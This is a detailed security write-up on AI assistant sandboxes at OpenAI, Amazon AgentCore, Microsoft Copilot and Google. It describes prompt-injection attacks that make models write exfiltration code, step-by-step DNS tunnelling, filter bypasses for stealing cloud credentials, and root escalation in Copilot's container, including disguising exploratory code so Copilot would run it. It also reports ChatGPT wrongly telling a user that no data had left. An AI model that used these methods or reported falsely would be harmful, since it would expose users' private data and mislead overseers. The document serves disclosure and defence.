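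The team found the name of another restricted storage area but could not open it. Google told the team that this identity could not alter the images Google uses to run the service, so an attacker could not have used it to plant code for other customers.

Google changed how developers deploy these agents and rewrote its documentation to explain which identities the service uses. It also advised customers to replace the default identity with one of their own that has only the permissions the agent needs. An attacker who took over the agent could still copy that identity's credentials, but could use them only for what the customer had allowed.

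## ChatGPT's DNS leak, fixed in February 2026

OpenAI blocked ordinary internet access from ChatGPT's container, but until 20 February 2026 the container could still send data to an outside server through DNS, the system that turns domain names into network addresses. The security company Check Point used DNS lookups to send a patient's name and medical assessment out of a conversation while ChatGPT told the user that nothing had left. Gemini's sandbox also blocked ordinary internet access, and Carta and Gardner could not get data out of it through DNS.

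### The container's network in January 2026

Less than a month before the fix, Willison (2026), in *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, examined what the container could reach. Ordinary network requests from code failed, but the standard installers for Python and JavaScript packages worked, so he had ChatGPT investigate its own environment. It found settings that directed the installers to a mirror, a server inside OpenAI's network that supplies copies of public packages. A program could get a charting library, for example, without contacting a public registry. The settings included a password for the mirror and the username "reader", which suggests that OpenAI meant the account only for downloads.

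ChatGPT also had a separate tool that downloaded files from public web addresses into the container. An attacker might try to leak private data by adding it to the address, as Piltch had done with ChatGPT's browsing tool in 2023. When Willison tried this, the tool rejected the address because it had not already appeared in the conversation. The browsing tool accepted a short address he had made up, but a filter blocked a longer one that contained his earlier prompts. He thought the arrangement was safe, though he wondered how it would hold up against an experienced security researcher.

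Willison's tests covered web requests and package installation, not DNS. Skadi Labs' *Playing in the ChatGPT Sandbox*, a blog post examining a container that OpenAI had built in December 2025, shows that DNS lookups worked. The container's settings listed a Microsoft DNS server, and a network test resolved google.com to an IP address. The blogger found nothing alarming and called the sandboxing thorough.

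### How a name lookup carries data

Before a program can contact www.example.com, it needs the site's numerical address. The program sends the name to a resolver, a server that finds addresses for many computers. If the resolver has no recent answer stored, the servers for .com direct it to the name server for example.com, which the domain's owner runs or chooses. The resolver sends that server the full name, including the "www", and returns the answer to the program.

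The owner of a domain can therefore record the names that programs look up under it, even if nobody has used those names before. DNS tunnelling turns this into a way of moving data:

1. The attacker registers a domain and runs a name server that records every query.
2. A program in the sandbox converts the stolen text into letters and digits, because domain names allow few other characters, and divides it into pieces.
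3. The program looks up a name made from one piece, a sequence number and the attacker's domain.
4. The resolver has never seen this name, so it sends the whole name to the attacker's server.
5. The attacker collects the pieces, puts them in order and decodes them.

The attacker's server can also put data in its answers, which the resolver returns to the sandbox. The channel then works in both directions.

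Blocking web access does not stop this, because the sandbox never connects to the attacker's machine. It contacts only the resolver, which the firewall allows, and the resolver contacts the attacker, so the website does not need to exist. Zenity Labs' *It's Always DNS in Claude’s Sandbox* describes the same weakness at Anthropic, where a proxy correctly refused a web request but the lookup had already carried the data out. BeyondTrust also found this channel in Amazon's AgentCore Code Interpreter.

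ChatGPT's container needed some DNS lookups because its settings identified the package mirror by hostname, but it had no obvious need to look up an unknown third party's domain.

### The capacity of a lookup

A full domain name can have up to 253 characters, with no more than 63 between dots. The dots, a sequence number and the attacker's domain take up some of that space, leaving about 180 characters for data. DNS treats capital and small letters as the same, so attackers commonly use base32, an encoding whose 32 symbols each carry five bits (2^5 = 32).

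180 characters × 5 bits = 900 bits, or 112 whole bytes per lookup

Sending a medical report of 50,000 bytes, roughly 8,000 words of plain text, would take 447 lookups at 112 bytes each. Skadi Labs found that ChatGPT's system stopped programs after about a minute, so a program would have to make seven or eight lookups a second to send the report in one run. It could also spread the lookups over several runs.

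The channel is poor for large files. Sending the 579 MB program that Carta and Gardner copied from Gemini's sandbox would take more than five million lookups. But an attacker who controls a language model can have it read the medical report first and pick out the important details. A patient's name and a two-sentence assessment might take 200 bytes, or two lookups.

### Check Point's three demonstrations

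Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (30 March 2026) describes three uses of the leak. In the first, a user pasted a malicious prompt into an ordinary conversation. Because the prompt remained part of the conversation, ChatGPT sent summaries of the user's later messages to Check Point's server.

People often copy prompts from websites that promise better results, so an attacker would not need an elaborate trick. Check Point suggests that an attacker could advertise the prompt as a way to unlock paid features for free. A user expecting such a hack might not be put off by long unreadable passages.

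For the second demonstration, the researchers built a GPT that acted as a personal doctor. A user described some symptoms and uploaded a PDF of lab results that included the patient's name. The GPT replied with a plausible assessment, and the researchers' server received both the assessment and the name. OpenAI does not let builders read users' conversations with their GPTs, but this builder could receive the most sensitive parts without the user doing anything beyond using the GPT as intended.

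The third demonstration was a remote shell, a command line that someone controls from another computer. The researchers put commands in DNS answers, and a program in the container ran them and returned the results through further DNS lookups. Neither the commands nor the results appeared in the chat, so the model could not refuse or filter them.

The remote shell stayed inside the container, and Check Point does not report escaping to the host or reaching another customer's container. OpenAI already lets users run commands in their own containers, but this shell let an outsider run commands in a victim's container, alongside the victim's uploaded files. This breached the boundary that OpenAI's engineer had described in 2023.

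### Why ChatGPT denied sending the data

During the doctor demonstration, the user asked whether ChatGPT had sent the uploaded data anywhere. ChatGPT answered that it had not and that the file was only in a secure internal location. According to Check Point Research, the model treated the container as unable to send data out, so it did not recognise the lookups as a transfer.

That explanation fits OpenAI's description of the container as having no direct internet access. But it is inferred from the model's behaviour, and the researchers had also written the GPT's instructions, which may have influenced the answer. Either way, to check the model's account against the actual network traffic, a user would have needed the resolver's logs.

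The user saw no approval dialog either. OpenAI shows one when a GPT uses an Action, a connection the GPT's builder has set up to an outside service such as a weather site. The dialog lists the destination and the data so that the user can refuse. The lookups did not trigger the dialog because they came from code in the container, not from an Action. In a companion post, Check Point explains that DNS activity did not count as outbound data sharing.

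The dialog and the model's caution both relied on the network block being complete, so one gap in the block defeated all three defences.

### What is known about the fix

OpenAI finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026. OpenAI told Check Point that it had already identified the underlying problem internally. Check Point is the only public source for this statement and does not say when OpenAI found the problem or how long the leak had been open.

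The technical details of the fix are not public. Check Point writes only that the fix closed the unintended path. One effective design would be a resolver that answers queries for the few internal names the container needs and rejects all others. Queries for an attacker's domain would then never leave OpenAI's network, even if the model followed the attacker's instructions. Limiting the number of lookups would help much less, because two lookups can carry a person's name and a short assessment.

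It is uncertain whether anyone exploited the leak. The Hacker News (2026) reported that there was no evidence of malicious use, and Check Point also found no indication of it, but neither explains what records were examined. A lack of user complaints would be weak evidence, because a victim would have seen a normal conversation.

A DNS fix can also fail later. Zenity Labs reported the leak in Claude's sandbox to Anthropic in November 2025 and confirmed on 12 December that Anthropic had closed it. In May 2026 the same test found the leak again, and Anthropic already knew that a newer deployment had reopened it. A provider therefore has to repeat the test whenever it changes the sandbox.

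### Aizen's earlier report concerned the browser

A year before OpenAI's fix, the independent security researcher Aizen (2025) described a different DNS leak in ChatGPT in *Dual Critical Failures*. According to Aizen, the lookups came from the user's browser, not from OpenAI's container. The leak is easy to mistake for an early discovery of Check Point's because the paper lists Code Interpreter as its target.

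The attack used Canvas, a ChatGPT side panel for editing documents and code. Willison (2024), in *ChatGPT Canvas can make API requests now, but it's complicated*, explains that Python in Canvas ran inside the user's browser, where it could contact websites but could not read files uploaded to ChatGPT. The code interpreter could read uploads but had no web access. Park draws the same distinction between the browser and the hosted container.

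Aizen's attack tried to combine the two. It started with a pickle, a file that stores Python objects and can run code when a program opens it. If a victim uploaded the file and asked ChatGPT to analyse it, the attacker's code would run in the hosted container, read secrets and print them as domain names. Canvas would display the names, and the victim's browser would look them up. OpenAI's firewall around the container could not stop these lookups because they came from the victim's own computer.

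The evidence for the first half is reasonably good. An error message shows that the code in a pickle ran and tried to open a connection. Zenity Labs later found that Claude opened pickles in the same unsafe way.

The evidence for the browser half is weaker. Aizen's log comes from a name server he set up on his own computer to answer for a test domain. It records queries from that computer, so it does not show that a name reached the public internet or that Canvas caused the lookup. The entries are dated 1 June, although Aizen gives the research period as December 2024 to January 2025. Browsers do not generally look up a domain name just because it appears as text, though some look up links in advance.

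Aizen writes that OpenAI dismissed the report, but his timeline also includes the words "Silent Patch", with no retest to support them. Filtering the container's DNS lookups would not affect the browser's, so OpenAI's 2026 fix neither confirms Aizen's finding nor shows that OpenAI had ignored an early warning about the container.

In the hosted sandbox, he tried several known methods for becoming root and tried to reach the cloud metadata endpoint, but all of these attempts failed. The paper describes code that could search the container for secrets but does not show a working credential for OpenAI's other systems.

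Check Point later demonstrated a leak on the user's side more convincingly. In June 2026, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that restricts outgoing requests to reduce data theft. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) describes how a web-page preview in ChatGPT could open a pop-up window that escaped those restrictions and sent out chat data. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September. Like Aizen's report, it concerned software that displays ChatGPT's output, where the container's network rules did not apply.

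### The package mirror as a route between accounts

The DNS demonstrations sent a victim's data to an outside server. In September 2026, Check Point reported that the package mirror could carry data from one customer's container to another's.

OpenAI prevented containers in different accounts from contacting each other, but they could all use the same mirror. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that the mirror's software let a container attach text to a package's entry, which a container in another account could read moments later. The researchers divided longer data into pieces, as in DNS tunnelling, but did not need a domain or a server of their own.

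The victim first had to paste a malicious prompt, open a shared conversation or use a malicious GPT. According to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026), one ordinary message then triggered the attack. ChatGPT answered it, but also fetched a hidden command from the mirror, read email in the victim's Gmail account and left the result on the mirror for the attacker. The container held no Gmail password, but the model could read the email because the victim had connected the account to ChatGPT.

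This was a failure of tenant isolation, though a narrower one than TechRadar's headline suggests. The attack required the victim's session to follow the planted instruction and copy the data to the mirror, so an attacker could not choose a stranger's container and read its files. Blocking outside DNS lookups would not have helped, because the data reached the attacker's account without leaving OpenAI's network. OpenAI shut down the mirror installation involved. Storing such text separately for each account, or making the shared entries read-only, would also prevent this kind of leak.

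Even a read-only service can carry signals if one customer can change how it responds to another. The abstract of a talk at AppSec Day Israel (2026) describes a channel based on the mirror's limits on login attempts. One container could trigger a temporary lockout that another could observe, so being locked out or not could represent one bit. The speakers say they used this to send commands and retrieve data, but the abstract doesn't include the transfer speed or OpenAI's response.

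By late August, ordinary ChatGPT's container still blocked outgoing connections and seemed to have lost the ability to install packages, according to The AI Wire's *Simon Willison's hands-on test of ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI had also launched ChatGPT Work, a separate mode for longer tasks. Willison found in *Understanding ChatGPT Work* (2026) that code run in this mode could use the internet, so an attacker there might not need DNS tunnelling.

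## Amazon's AgentCore Code Interpreter: credentials and DNS in a mode described as isolated

AgentCore is a set of AWS services for companies that build their own AI agents. Its Code Interpreter runs the code those agents write. In 2025 AWS offered a sandbox mode for the interpreter and described the mode as "complete isolation with no external network access". Researchers at three security companies found that code in this mode could read cloud credentials or exchange data with an outside server through DNS. AWS called this expected behaviour but closed the DNS route in April 2026, a month after the details became public.

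Suppose a retailer builds a chatbot on AgentCore so that suppliers can upload price lists and compare them with past orders. AWS supplies a fresh microVM for each session, and the retailer chooses the network mode and the code's execution role. In ChatGPT, OpenAI makes both of those choices. AWS and its customers share the work of setting up AgentCore's sandbox, and much of this case became an argument over which of them had to prevent the leak.

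### Network modes and the S3 exception

Code Interpreter has three network modes. Public mode lets code contact the whole internet. VPC mode connects the interpreter to a virtual private cloud, a private network inside AWS whose rules the customer writes. Sandbox mode restricts network access without requiring the customer to write those rules. *Sandboxed to Compromised*, a September 2025 report by the cloud security company Sonrai Security, lists only the public and sandbox modes, so sandbox mode was the obvious choice for a customer that wanted isolation at that time.

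From the start, sandbox mode made an exception to its isolation by letting code reach S3, Amazon's file storage service, and AWS documented how to do it. According to BeyondTrust, this access was a key customer requirement. That is plausible because the retailer's past orders are probably files in S3, and the code needs them to make a comparison.

Both weaknesses that researchers later reported began with the way the sandbox reads files from S3. Code in the sandbox contacts S3 over the network, as a program anywhere else would, although AWS could have attached the necessary files to the microVM as a disk. The sandbox therefore needs a DNS resolver to look up S3's address, and the execution role's credentials to prove that it may read the retailer's files.

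### Credentials behind a text filter

Nigel Sood, a researcher at Sonrai Security, showed in *AWS AgentCore* that anyone with permission to run code in a customer's interpreter could act with the interpreter's role, even if their own account had far fewer permissions. For example, a junior developer at the retailer might be unable to open the order files directly but could open them by running code in the interpreter.

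Sood also noticed that some S3 operations worked in sandbox mode. He concluded that the role's credentials had to be somewhere in the sandbox and looked for them at the metadata endpoint, the internal address where a cloud machine gets its credentials.

Sood's first requests failed because a filter in front of the interpreter rejected submitted code that contained the endpoint's address or part of the usual path. The filter checked only the text of the code before it ran, so it could miss an address that the program assembled from pieces while running or stored in encoded form. Sood tried both methods, and the endpoint returned the role's temporary credentials.

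A network rule that blocked the endpoint would have been much harder to evade. But it would also have cut the sandbox off from the credentials it needed for S3, unless AWS had a proxy outside the microVM sign S3 requests instead. Anthropic uses a similar arrangement for Claude Code's GitHub access.

Inside the sandbox, the credentials could be used for little except S3. If the retailer's role can read order files and edit a customer database, code in the sandbox still cannot edit the database, because its requests never reach the database service. But someone who copies the credentials to a laptop can use every permission attached to the role, because the laptop has an ordinary internet connection.

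Sood tested this with an AWS service that reports which identity a set of credentials belongs to. His request failed inside the sandbox but succeeded from his own computer. He also showed that a role with certain AgentCore permissions could be used to gain access to a second, more powerful role. The network mode restricted where code could use the role without reducing the role's permissions.

He extracted the credentials by printing them, as Carta and Gardner did with Gemini's program file. That works for someone who can run code in the interpreter and read its output. A supplier who had hidden instructions in a price list would need another way to extract them, because the output would go to the retailer's chatbot.

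The theft would also be hard to spot afterwards. AWS's activity log attributes actions taken with stolen credentials to the interpreter, whose legitimate work may look much the same. By default, the log did not record code runs in the interpreter.

After Sonrai's report, AWS published *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, which warns that "any code or actor running inside the VM can access these credentials", whatever the network mode. BeyondTrust's later study, *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation*, points out that an interpreter created without an execution role has no credentials to steal. Customers whose code needs no AWS services can therefore avoid the problem by omitting the role.

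### Default roles with access to a whole account

The harm a thief can do with stolen credentials depends on the role's permissions, and AWS made it easy to use a role with too many. Its starter toolkit, which sets up an agent with a few commands, can create the role automatically. BeyondTrust found that the toolkit's default role could read every S3 bucket (a named storage area) in the customer's account. It also had full access to DynamoDB, an AWS database service, and to every password and key in Secrets Manager, where companies keep the credentials for their other systems. Some open-source examples used the same role for code interpreters.

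A customer could make this mistake without using the toolkit, because Code Interpreter accepts any role that trusts AgentCore as a whole, including one written for a different part of the service. For example, a gateway that connects an agent to outside systems may well need a role that can read stored passwords. AWS would let the retailer attach that role to a program that compares price lists, even though the program does not need the passwords.

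Unit 42 examined the roles that the toolkit generated for agents and called the result "Agent God Mode". An agent with such a role could download the software package of any other agent in the account, run code in any of the account's interpreters, and read or alter other agents' stored conversations. Access to the conversations required a memory identifier that an attacker would be unlikely to guess, but the researchers found one in another agent's software package.

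Each interpreter has its own role, so permission to use any interpreter can give an agent access to data it doesn't need. For example, an attacker who takes over an agent that answers questions about opening hours could look for an interpreter with access to payroll files and run code there.

AWS told Unit 42 that these roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to its documentation. The advice is sound, but it leaves an awkward default in place. Many developers start with a toolkit because they do not yet know which permissions their agent needs, and once the prototype works, they have little reason to find out.

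### A two-way channel through DNS

Kinnaird McQuade of BeyondTrust found that DNS queries could leave the sandbox. He had an interpreter in sandbox mode try to contact a web address under a domain he was monitoring. The connection failed, as AWS's description implied it should, but the DNS lookup had already reached the monitoring server. Check Point later used the same kind of leak to extract a patient's details from ChatGPT.

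AWS reproduced the result within three days and asked for a demonstration of two-way communication and a remote shell. McQuade built one in which his server hid commands in the IP addresses it returned. A program in the sandbox ran the commands and sent the output back in further DNS lookups.

The DNS channel could carry more data out of the sandbox than into it. Each answer carried three characters of encoded text, a little over two bytes of the original command, while each lookup could carry up to 45 bytes of output. A 30-character command therefore took 14 answers, but an attacker mostly needs capacity for output. BeyondTrust's demonstration took three files of made-up customer records, keys and revenue figures from S3. The files totaled 601 bytes, which fits in about 15 lookups.

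BeyondTrust started the attack with prompt injection, using a spreadsheet whose hidden instructions told the model to write the attacker's program. Whether this step works depends on the chatbot and the model, and BeyondTrust doesn't report how often it does. Once the program was running, the attack no longer involved the model. The program could read S3 using the interpreter's role, so the attacker didn't have to steal the credentials.

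Unit 42 found the same channel independently and reported it in *Cracks in the Bedrock* (Hadad, 2026). The team found two undocumented entries in the interpreter's metadata. AWS uses these entries to upload service logs. One was a pre-signed URL, a link that grants access without separate credentials, for a storage bucket in an internal AWS account. The other identified an encryption key.

The log address suggested that the sandbox delivered logs to S3, which would require it to look up S3's name, so the team tested whether it could look up other names. Google.com resolved. The team then tried a domain whose name server it controlled, and that server received the test data.

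The log address only allowed uploads to one specific location, which limited the risk. The team deliberately broke the address's signature and got an error message that revealed an internal key's identifier. It used this identifier to obtain the number of the AWS account behind the service. AWS confirmed that neither the key nor the account belonged to a customer. An account number helps someone map a provider's infrastructure, but it doesn't give them access to anything.

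Both teams reported their findings privately before publishing. The dates come from the disclosure histories of BeyondTrust and Unit 42.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | BeyondTrust reports that DNS lookups leave sandbox mode |
| 4 September | AWS reproduces the leak |
| 20 October | BeyondTrust submits a working remote shell |
| 1 November | AWS deploys a fix |
| 17 November | AWS tells BeyondTrust it has withdrawn the fix; Unit 42 reports its findings |
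| 23 December | AWS decides not to fix the leak and to change its documentation instead |
| 16 March 2026 | BeyondTrust publishes |
| 7 April | Unit 42 publishes |
| 15 April | AWS closes the DNS channel |

AWS attributed the withdrawal to "other factors" and said it was working on a more robust solution, but five weeks later it had decided against one. AWS rated the finding's severity 7.5 out of 10 and sent McQuade a $100 gift card for its merchandise shop.

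### What sandbox mode allowed after April

AWS's eventual fix was to stop resolving outsiders' domain names, so lookups no longer reach an attacker's server.

Gebala (2026), in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, tested all three network modes on 26 April. In sandbox mode, outside domain names no longer resolved. The names of several AWS services still resolved, but code could connect only to S3. Gebala concludes that AWS had tightened the mode before Unit 42's report came out on 7 April, but BeyondTrust dates the fix to 15 April. Gebala also suggests that Unit 42 may have been testing what is now public mode. That does not fit the evidence either, because public mode allows both ordinary connections and DNS lookups, while Unit 42 and BeyondTrust both saw connections fail and lookups succeed.

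Gebala's more useful result concerns VPC mode, which AWS had recommended to customers who wanted complete isolation. He set up a private network with no route to the internet, and code inside it could still resolve google.com. The standard resolver in an AWS private network looks up any name, even if the program asking can't contact the site. Gebala did not run a name server to catch stolen data, but DNS tunnelling requires only these lookups. When he added AWS's DNS firewall with a short allowlist, the outside lookups stopped. After 15 April, a customer who had moved from sandbox mode to VPC mode without adding the firewall could have been less protected than one who had stayed in sandbox mode.

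Code in sandbox mode could still send data out through S3. In Sonrai Security's *Global S3*, Sood reports that it could read from and write to buckets belonging to other organisations. An attacker can open an AWS account, create a bucket and have the code put files there. The interpreter did not need an execution role, because the attacker could make the bucket public or supply a pre-signed link. Sood and McQuade used this to build another remote shell. A single upload can hold an entire file, so the attacker no longer has to split it into 45-byte pieces.

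Sood does not consider this a vulnerability, because AWS cannot know which buckets a customer needs and a new restriction could break working applications. He recommends VPC mode with a policy that lists the permitted buckets, so that attempts to upload to any other bucket return an error.

AWS now describes sandbox mode more cautiously. Its *Resource management* page says the mode provides "limited external network access to AWS services" and names S3. An automated compliance check described in *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check* marks any custom interpreter in sandbox or public mode as non-compliant.

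### Expected behaviour, or less than AWS had promised

AWS cites what it calls the shared responsibility model, under which it secures the service and customers decide what their own code and identities may do. When Sonrai reported the readable credentials, AWS answered that access to the metadata endpoint was expected and that customers had to avoid giving interpreters excessive permissions. AWS told BeyondTrust that its services were "operating as expected" and that sandbox mode resolved DNS names so that S3 would work.

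This argument is fair for the credentials. Ordinary AWS machines have worked the same way for years, and a program allowed to use a role can generally find the role's credentials. The customer also knows what the code is for, while AWS cannot tell how many storage buckets the retailer's interpreter should read.

The researchers respond that customers relied on AWS's description when they chose their roles. Unit 42 argues that people who trusted the sandbox often gave it powerful roles that they would never have given an interpreter in public mode. A retailer that had read "complete isolation" in AWS's documentation could reasonably think a broad role was safe because nothing could get out, and AWS could hardly expect customers to guard against a leak in those circumstances.

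AWS's defence is weaker on DNS. Limiting the role protects files in S3 but not data already in the sandbox. If one supplier's hidden instructions run in a sandbox that holds another supplier's confidential prices, the program can send those prices out through DNS without any role. Access to S3 explains why the sandbox needed a resolver, but not why the resolver had to forward queries for third-party domains. S3 kept working after the April fix blocked those queries.

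AWS's actions also suggest that it had wanted stronger isolation than the level it later defended. The service had a filter meant to keep code away from the metadata endpoint, and AWS deployed a fix for the DNS leak before withdrawing it. OpenAI similarly dismissed reports that knowledge files could be downloaded, although it had tried to protect those files.

Neither side claimed that one AWS customer could reach another's data. BeyondTrust praised the microVM design, and no team reported escaping from it. But the AWS customer here is the retailer, whose suppliers all use the same chatbot. If the interpreter's role can read every supplier's files, a supplier who took control of the interpreter could read them too, and AWS's isolation between accounts cannot prevent that.

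### Why a token requirement protects some machines

Unit 42 also reported a weakness in how AgentCore's metadata endpoint answered requests. The weakness concerned the interpreter less than AgentCore Runtime, which runs an agent's main program.

The risk there is server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker gets a server to send a request on the attacker's behalf. Suppose the retailer's agent can fetch and summarise web pages, and a supplier gives it the metadata endpoint's address instead of a web page's. The supplier cannot contact that address from outside, but the agent's machine can. The agent fetches the role's credentials and may show them to the supplier.

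AgentCore's endpoint answered a single plain request, so this trick could work wherever the application failed to check addresses. AWS's newer version of the endpoint requires two steps. According to Trend Micro's security guidance for AgentCore, a program must first send a different type of request, called PUT, to get a session token. It must then include the token in a header, an extra line of information sent with a request, when it asks for the credentials.

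A feature that only fetches pages usually lets an outsider control just the address. It sends an ordinary GET request without the required header, so if the outsider gives it the endpoint's address, the endpoint rejects the request.

Code in an interpreter has no such limits. It can send both kinds of request with any headers, so it can request a token and then use it. The token shows only that the program making the request can do more than fetch an address, not who is making the request. Unit 42 acknowledges that the missing token requirement was not a vulnerability in the interpreter itself, which is meant to run arbitrary code. BeyondTrust's later study confirmed that code could complete both steps and collect the credentials.

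Since 14 February 2026, AWS has required the token by default for all newly deployed agents. The requirement also covers new interpreters and browsers in accounts that had not used these services before that date. Other accounts' interpreters accept requests with or without a token. Customers can turn on the requirement for older agents through a setting described in AWS's *RuntimeMetadataConfiguration*.

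Gebala's test shows what this changes. His interpreter's endpoint refused a request without a token, but it was still willing to issue one.

Any flaw that lets an attacker run commands in the microVM therefore still gives access to the role. In September 2026, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported two such flaws, found by BeyondTrust, in AgentCore's SDK, the library developers use to build on the service. The headline of *A Package Name Was All It Took to Reach an AI Agent's AWS Credentials* (Smith, 2026) suggests that the attacker had to supply little more than a package name.

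### Metadata endpoints reached through web requests

Other assistants have exposed metadata endpoints without running an attacker's code. Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building custom chatbots, lets builders add an action that sends a web request. In 2024 the security company Tenable used this action to reach the metadata endpoint of the machine that sent the requests.

Copilot Studio rejected the endpoint's address, and the endpoint refused requests that lacked a particular header or carried a header showing that another server had forwarded them. Tenable's *SSRFing the Web with the Help of Copilot Studio* describes how researchers bypassed both of these Microsoft defences. They entered the address of their own server, which redirected the request to the endpoint, and Copilot Studio did not block the new destination. Copilot Studio also let builders write their own headers, so the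 researchers added the required one, formatted in a way that stopped the endpoint from recognising the forwarding header.

Header checks, like AWS's token, rely on the attacker being unable to shape the request. Copilot Studio gave builders that ability as a feature.

The endpoint returned access tokens for a Microsoft identity, which the researchers used to get the master keys to an internal database. A firewall blocked connections to the database from the public internet but allowed them from Microsoft's own machines, including the one Copilot Studio used, so the researchers could read from and write to the database through the chatbot. Copilot Studio's customers shared this infrastructure. Tenable tested from several customer accounts and saw no other customer's information immediately available, but it could not establish how much harm write access might do.

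Microsoft rated the flaw critical. According to Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio SSRF* (2024), Microsoft received the report on 21 June, and versions from 31 July onwards were not affected.

A similar flaw appeared in ChatGPT a year later. OpenAI did not properly check the addresses that builders entered for Actions, which connect their GPTs to outside services. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Exposed Underlying Cloud Infrastructure* (2025) reports that Jacob Krut, an engineer at Open Security, used an Action to obtain an access token for ChatGPT's identity in Microsoft's cloud. The token could have given access to parts of OpenAI's infrastructure, though the article does not describe Krut using it. OpenAI rated the flaw as high severity and quickly patched it.

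Aizen had tried and failed to reach a metadata endpoint from ChatGPT's code container, but Krut reached one through a feature that doesn't run code for the user. Blocking the endpoint's address only in the sandbox doesn't protect the provider's other servers that send requests for users, and those servers are more likely to use the provider's own identities.

AI agents make such requests easier to trigger, because the attacker can ask in plain language. ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent in an AWS account* (2026) summarises an attack that Zenity Labs demonstrated on AgentCore. The researchers used a prompt to make a publicly accessible agent query the metadata endpoint with its web tool and reveal its credentials. They then used the credentials from outside to read conversations, download code and alter the memories of every other AgentCore agent in the same account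 and region. The agent's default role allowed all these actions. Zenity's findings appeared in October 2026, six months after Unit 42 published AWS's warning against using the toolkit's default roles in production.

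## Microsoft 365 Copilot: from root in the container to control of the host

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. It can search a user's email, files, calendar and chats, and it runs Python in a hosted sandbox to analyse spreadsheets or create documents. Researchers gained root access inside that sandbox in 2025 and again in 2026. The 2025 team found nothing valuable there. In 2026 a researcher also took control of the host, which had the internet access the sandbox lacked. An attacker who controlled the host could have sent out a victim's files and given instructions to the victim's Copilot.

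### A program that root looked up in the wrong folder

Microsoft added a live Python sandbox to Copilot's business version in April 2025. *How we Rooted Copilot* (Bernard, 2025) describes how the Dutch security company Eye Security explored it. Copilot usually ran the commands the team asked for, but sometimes explained them instead. As in ChatGPT's sandbox, a Python process ran the code under an ordinary account.

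A maintenance script running as root used a standard Linux program every two seconds to check on the Python process. The script gave the program's name but not its location, so Linux searched a list of folders in order and ran the first match. Ordinary code could write to a folder searched before the correct one. The team put its own program there under the same name, and the script ran it as root.

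Park had suggested that ChatGPT's sandbox might have a similar weakness. Microsoft could fix the one in Copilot by giving the program's full path in the script, so that Linux doesn't search for it, or by stopping ordinary code from writing to the folder. Bernard does not say which it did.

As root, the team could look through parts of the container that had been off limits, but Bernard sums up the gain as "Absolutely nothing!" Root's folder was empty, the logs held nothing interesting, and Microsoft had patched every known way of breaking out. The container also had no outgoing network access, though it included a web proxy that Bernard took to be preparation for a later version.

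Eye Security reported the flaw on 18 April 2025. On 25 July Microsoft told the team that it had fixed the flaw, which it rated as moderate. Microsoft paid bounties only for important and critical flaws, so it publicly acknowledged the team but paid no money. Techzine's *Critical vulnerability discovered in Copilot Enterprise* (2025) overstated the rating in its headline. Bernard also mentions access to an internal control panel for Copilot and 21 other Microsoft services, but that access seems to have come from a separate weakness in how those services handled logins.

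### The argument over root in a disposable container

Programmers on the forum Hacker News disagreed about whether the finding mattered. In the discussion, *How We Rooted Copilot* (2025), Willison wrote that root access "turned out not to really matter". With no network access and no way out of the container, the team could only damage the container itself, which nobody else used. Another commenter thought it would be silly for Microsoft to pay for a harmless route to root, because it would then have to pay for every other one.

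Others replied that attackers combine flaws, and that someone who knows how to become root can keep quiet about it until a way out of the container appears. One commenter compared ignoring the root flaw to leaving a new house unlocked because there is nothing in it to steal yet.

One commenter argued that Microsoft should not have called root access a vulnerability unless it was willing to pay something for reports of it. A researcher who expects no payment for a route to root has a reason to hold it back until they can combine it with an escape and claim a larger reward.

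Michael Bargury, a security researcher who writes the blog mbgsec (2025), praised Microsoft's "very good hygiene" but recognised the mistake, having used a similar one years earlier to escape from the code sandbox of Zapier, an automation company. He described the cause as an entry point, the first program a container runs, that untrusted code could modify. This description is slightly loose, because Eye Security replaced a program used by a second script that the entry point started and left the entry point itself unchanged. It fits the next finding exactly.

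### A second route to root

On 6 August 2026, Ori Lahav of Rubrik Zero Labs, the research team of the data-security company Rubrik, published *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*, an account of several months' work on Copilot's sandbox. He reports that Copilot refused to run code that seemed to explore its environment but usually ran the same code when he disguised it as ordinary work.

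From the ordinary account, he found the container well protected. It had no internet access or working DNS, and a local proxy rejected every web request. The metadata endpoint did not respond. He could not contact other Copilot sessions on the same account or a different one.

He then checked the permissions on the container's start-up script, which ran as root, and found that the ordinary account could edit it. The Linux shell reads a script piece by piece as it runs, so it can run lines that someone adds further down after the script has started. The script normally waited at its last line for as long as the sandbox was in use.

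Lahav had to get the script past that line without disrupting the services that Microsoft's platform monitored, because the platform reset the sandbox whenever one of them stayed down. His attempts failed until he rebuilt the set-up on his own virtual machine and found that one service was not restarting properly. After he corrected this, the method worked in Copilot too. The simple fix is to remove the ordinary account's permission to edit the script.

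Lahav agreed with Bernard that root was of little use on its own in a disposable container with no network. But root access let him record the container's network traffic, and one message contained the name of Azure Container Apps, a Microsoft cloud service. He worked out from this and the sandbox's settings that Copilot ran its code in dynamic sessions, a Container Apps feature that any Azure customer can rent.

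Microsoft had already stated publicly that Microsoft Copilot used over 400,000 dynamic sessions a day (Chu, 2024, *Azure Container Apps dynamic sessions general availability, and more*). A commenter in the 2025 discussion had also suggested that Copilot's sandbox might run on this feature. Chu does not distinguish between the products called Copilot, so the recorded traffic was still useful confirmation.

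### Experiments on a rented copy

Lahav rented dynamic sessions through his own Azure account and found the same files, services and route to root as in Copilot. Each experiment in Copilot had required a prompt, a model that would run the code and a file to download afterwards. The rented sessions have an API, documented in Microsoft's *Serverless code interpreter sessions in Azure Container Apps*, so his own program could send code and collect the results without a model that could block or alter them.

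An attacker could rent the same copy and practise there without leaving strange conversations in Copilot. But renting also makes the sandbox easier for honest researchers to test, and Lahav reported what he found.

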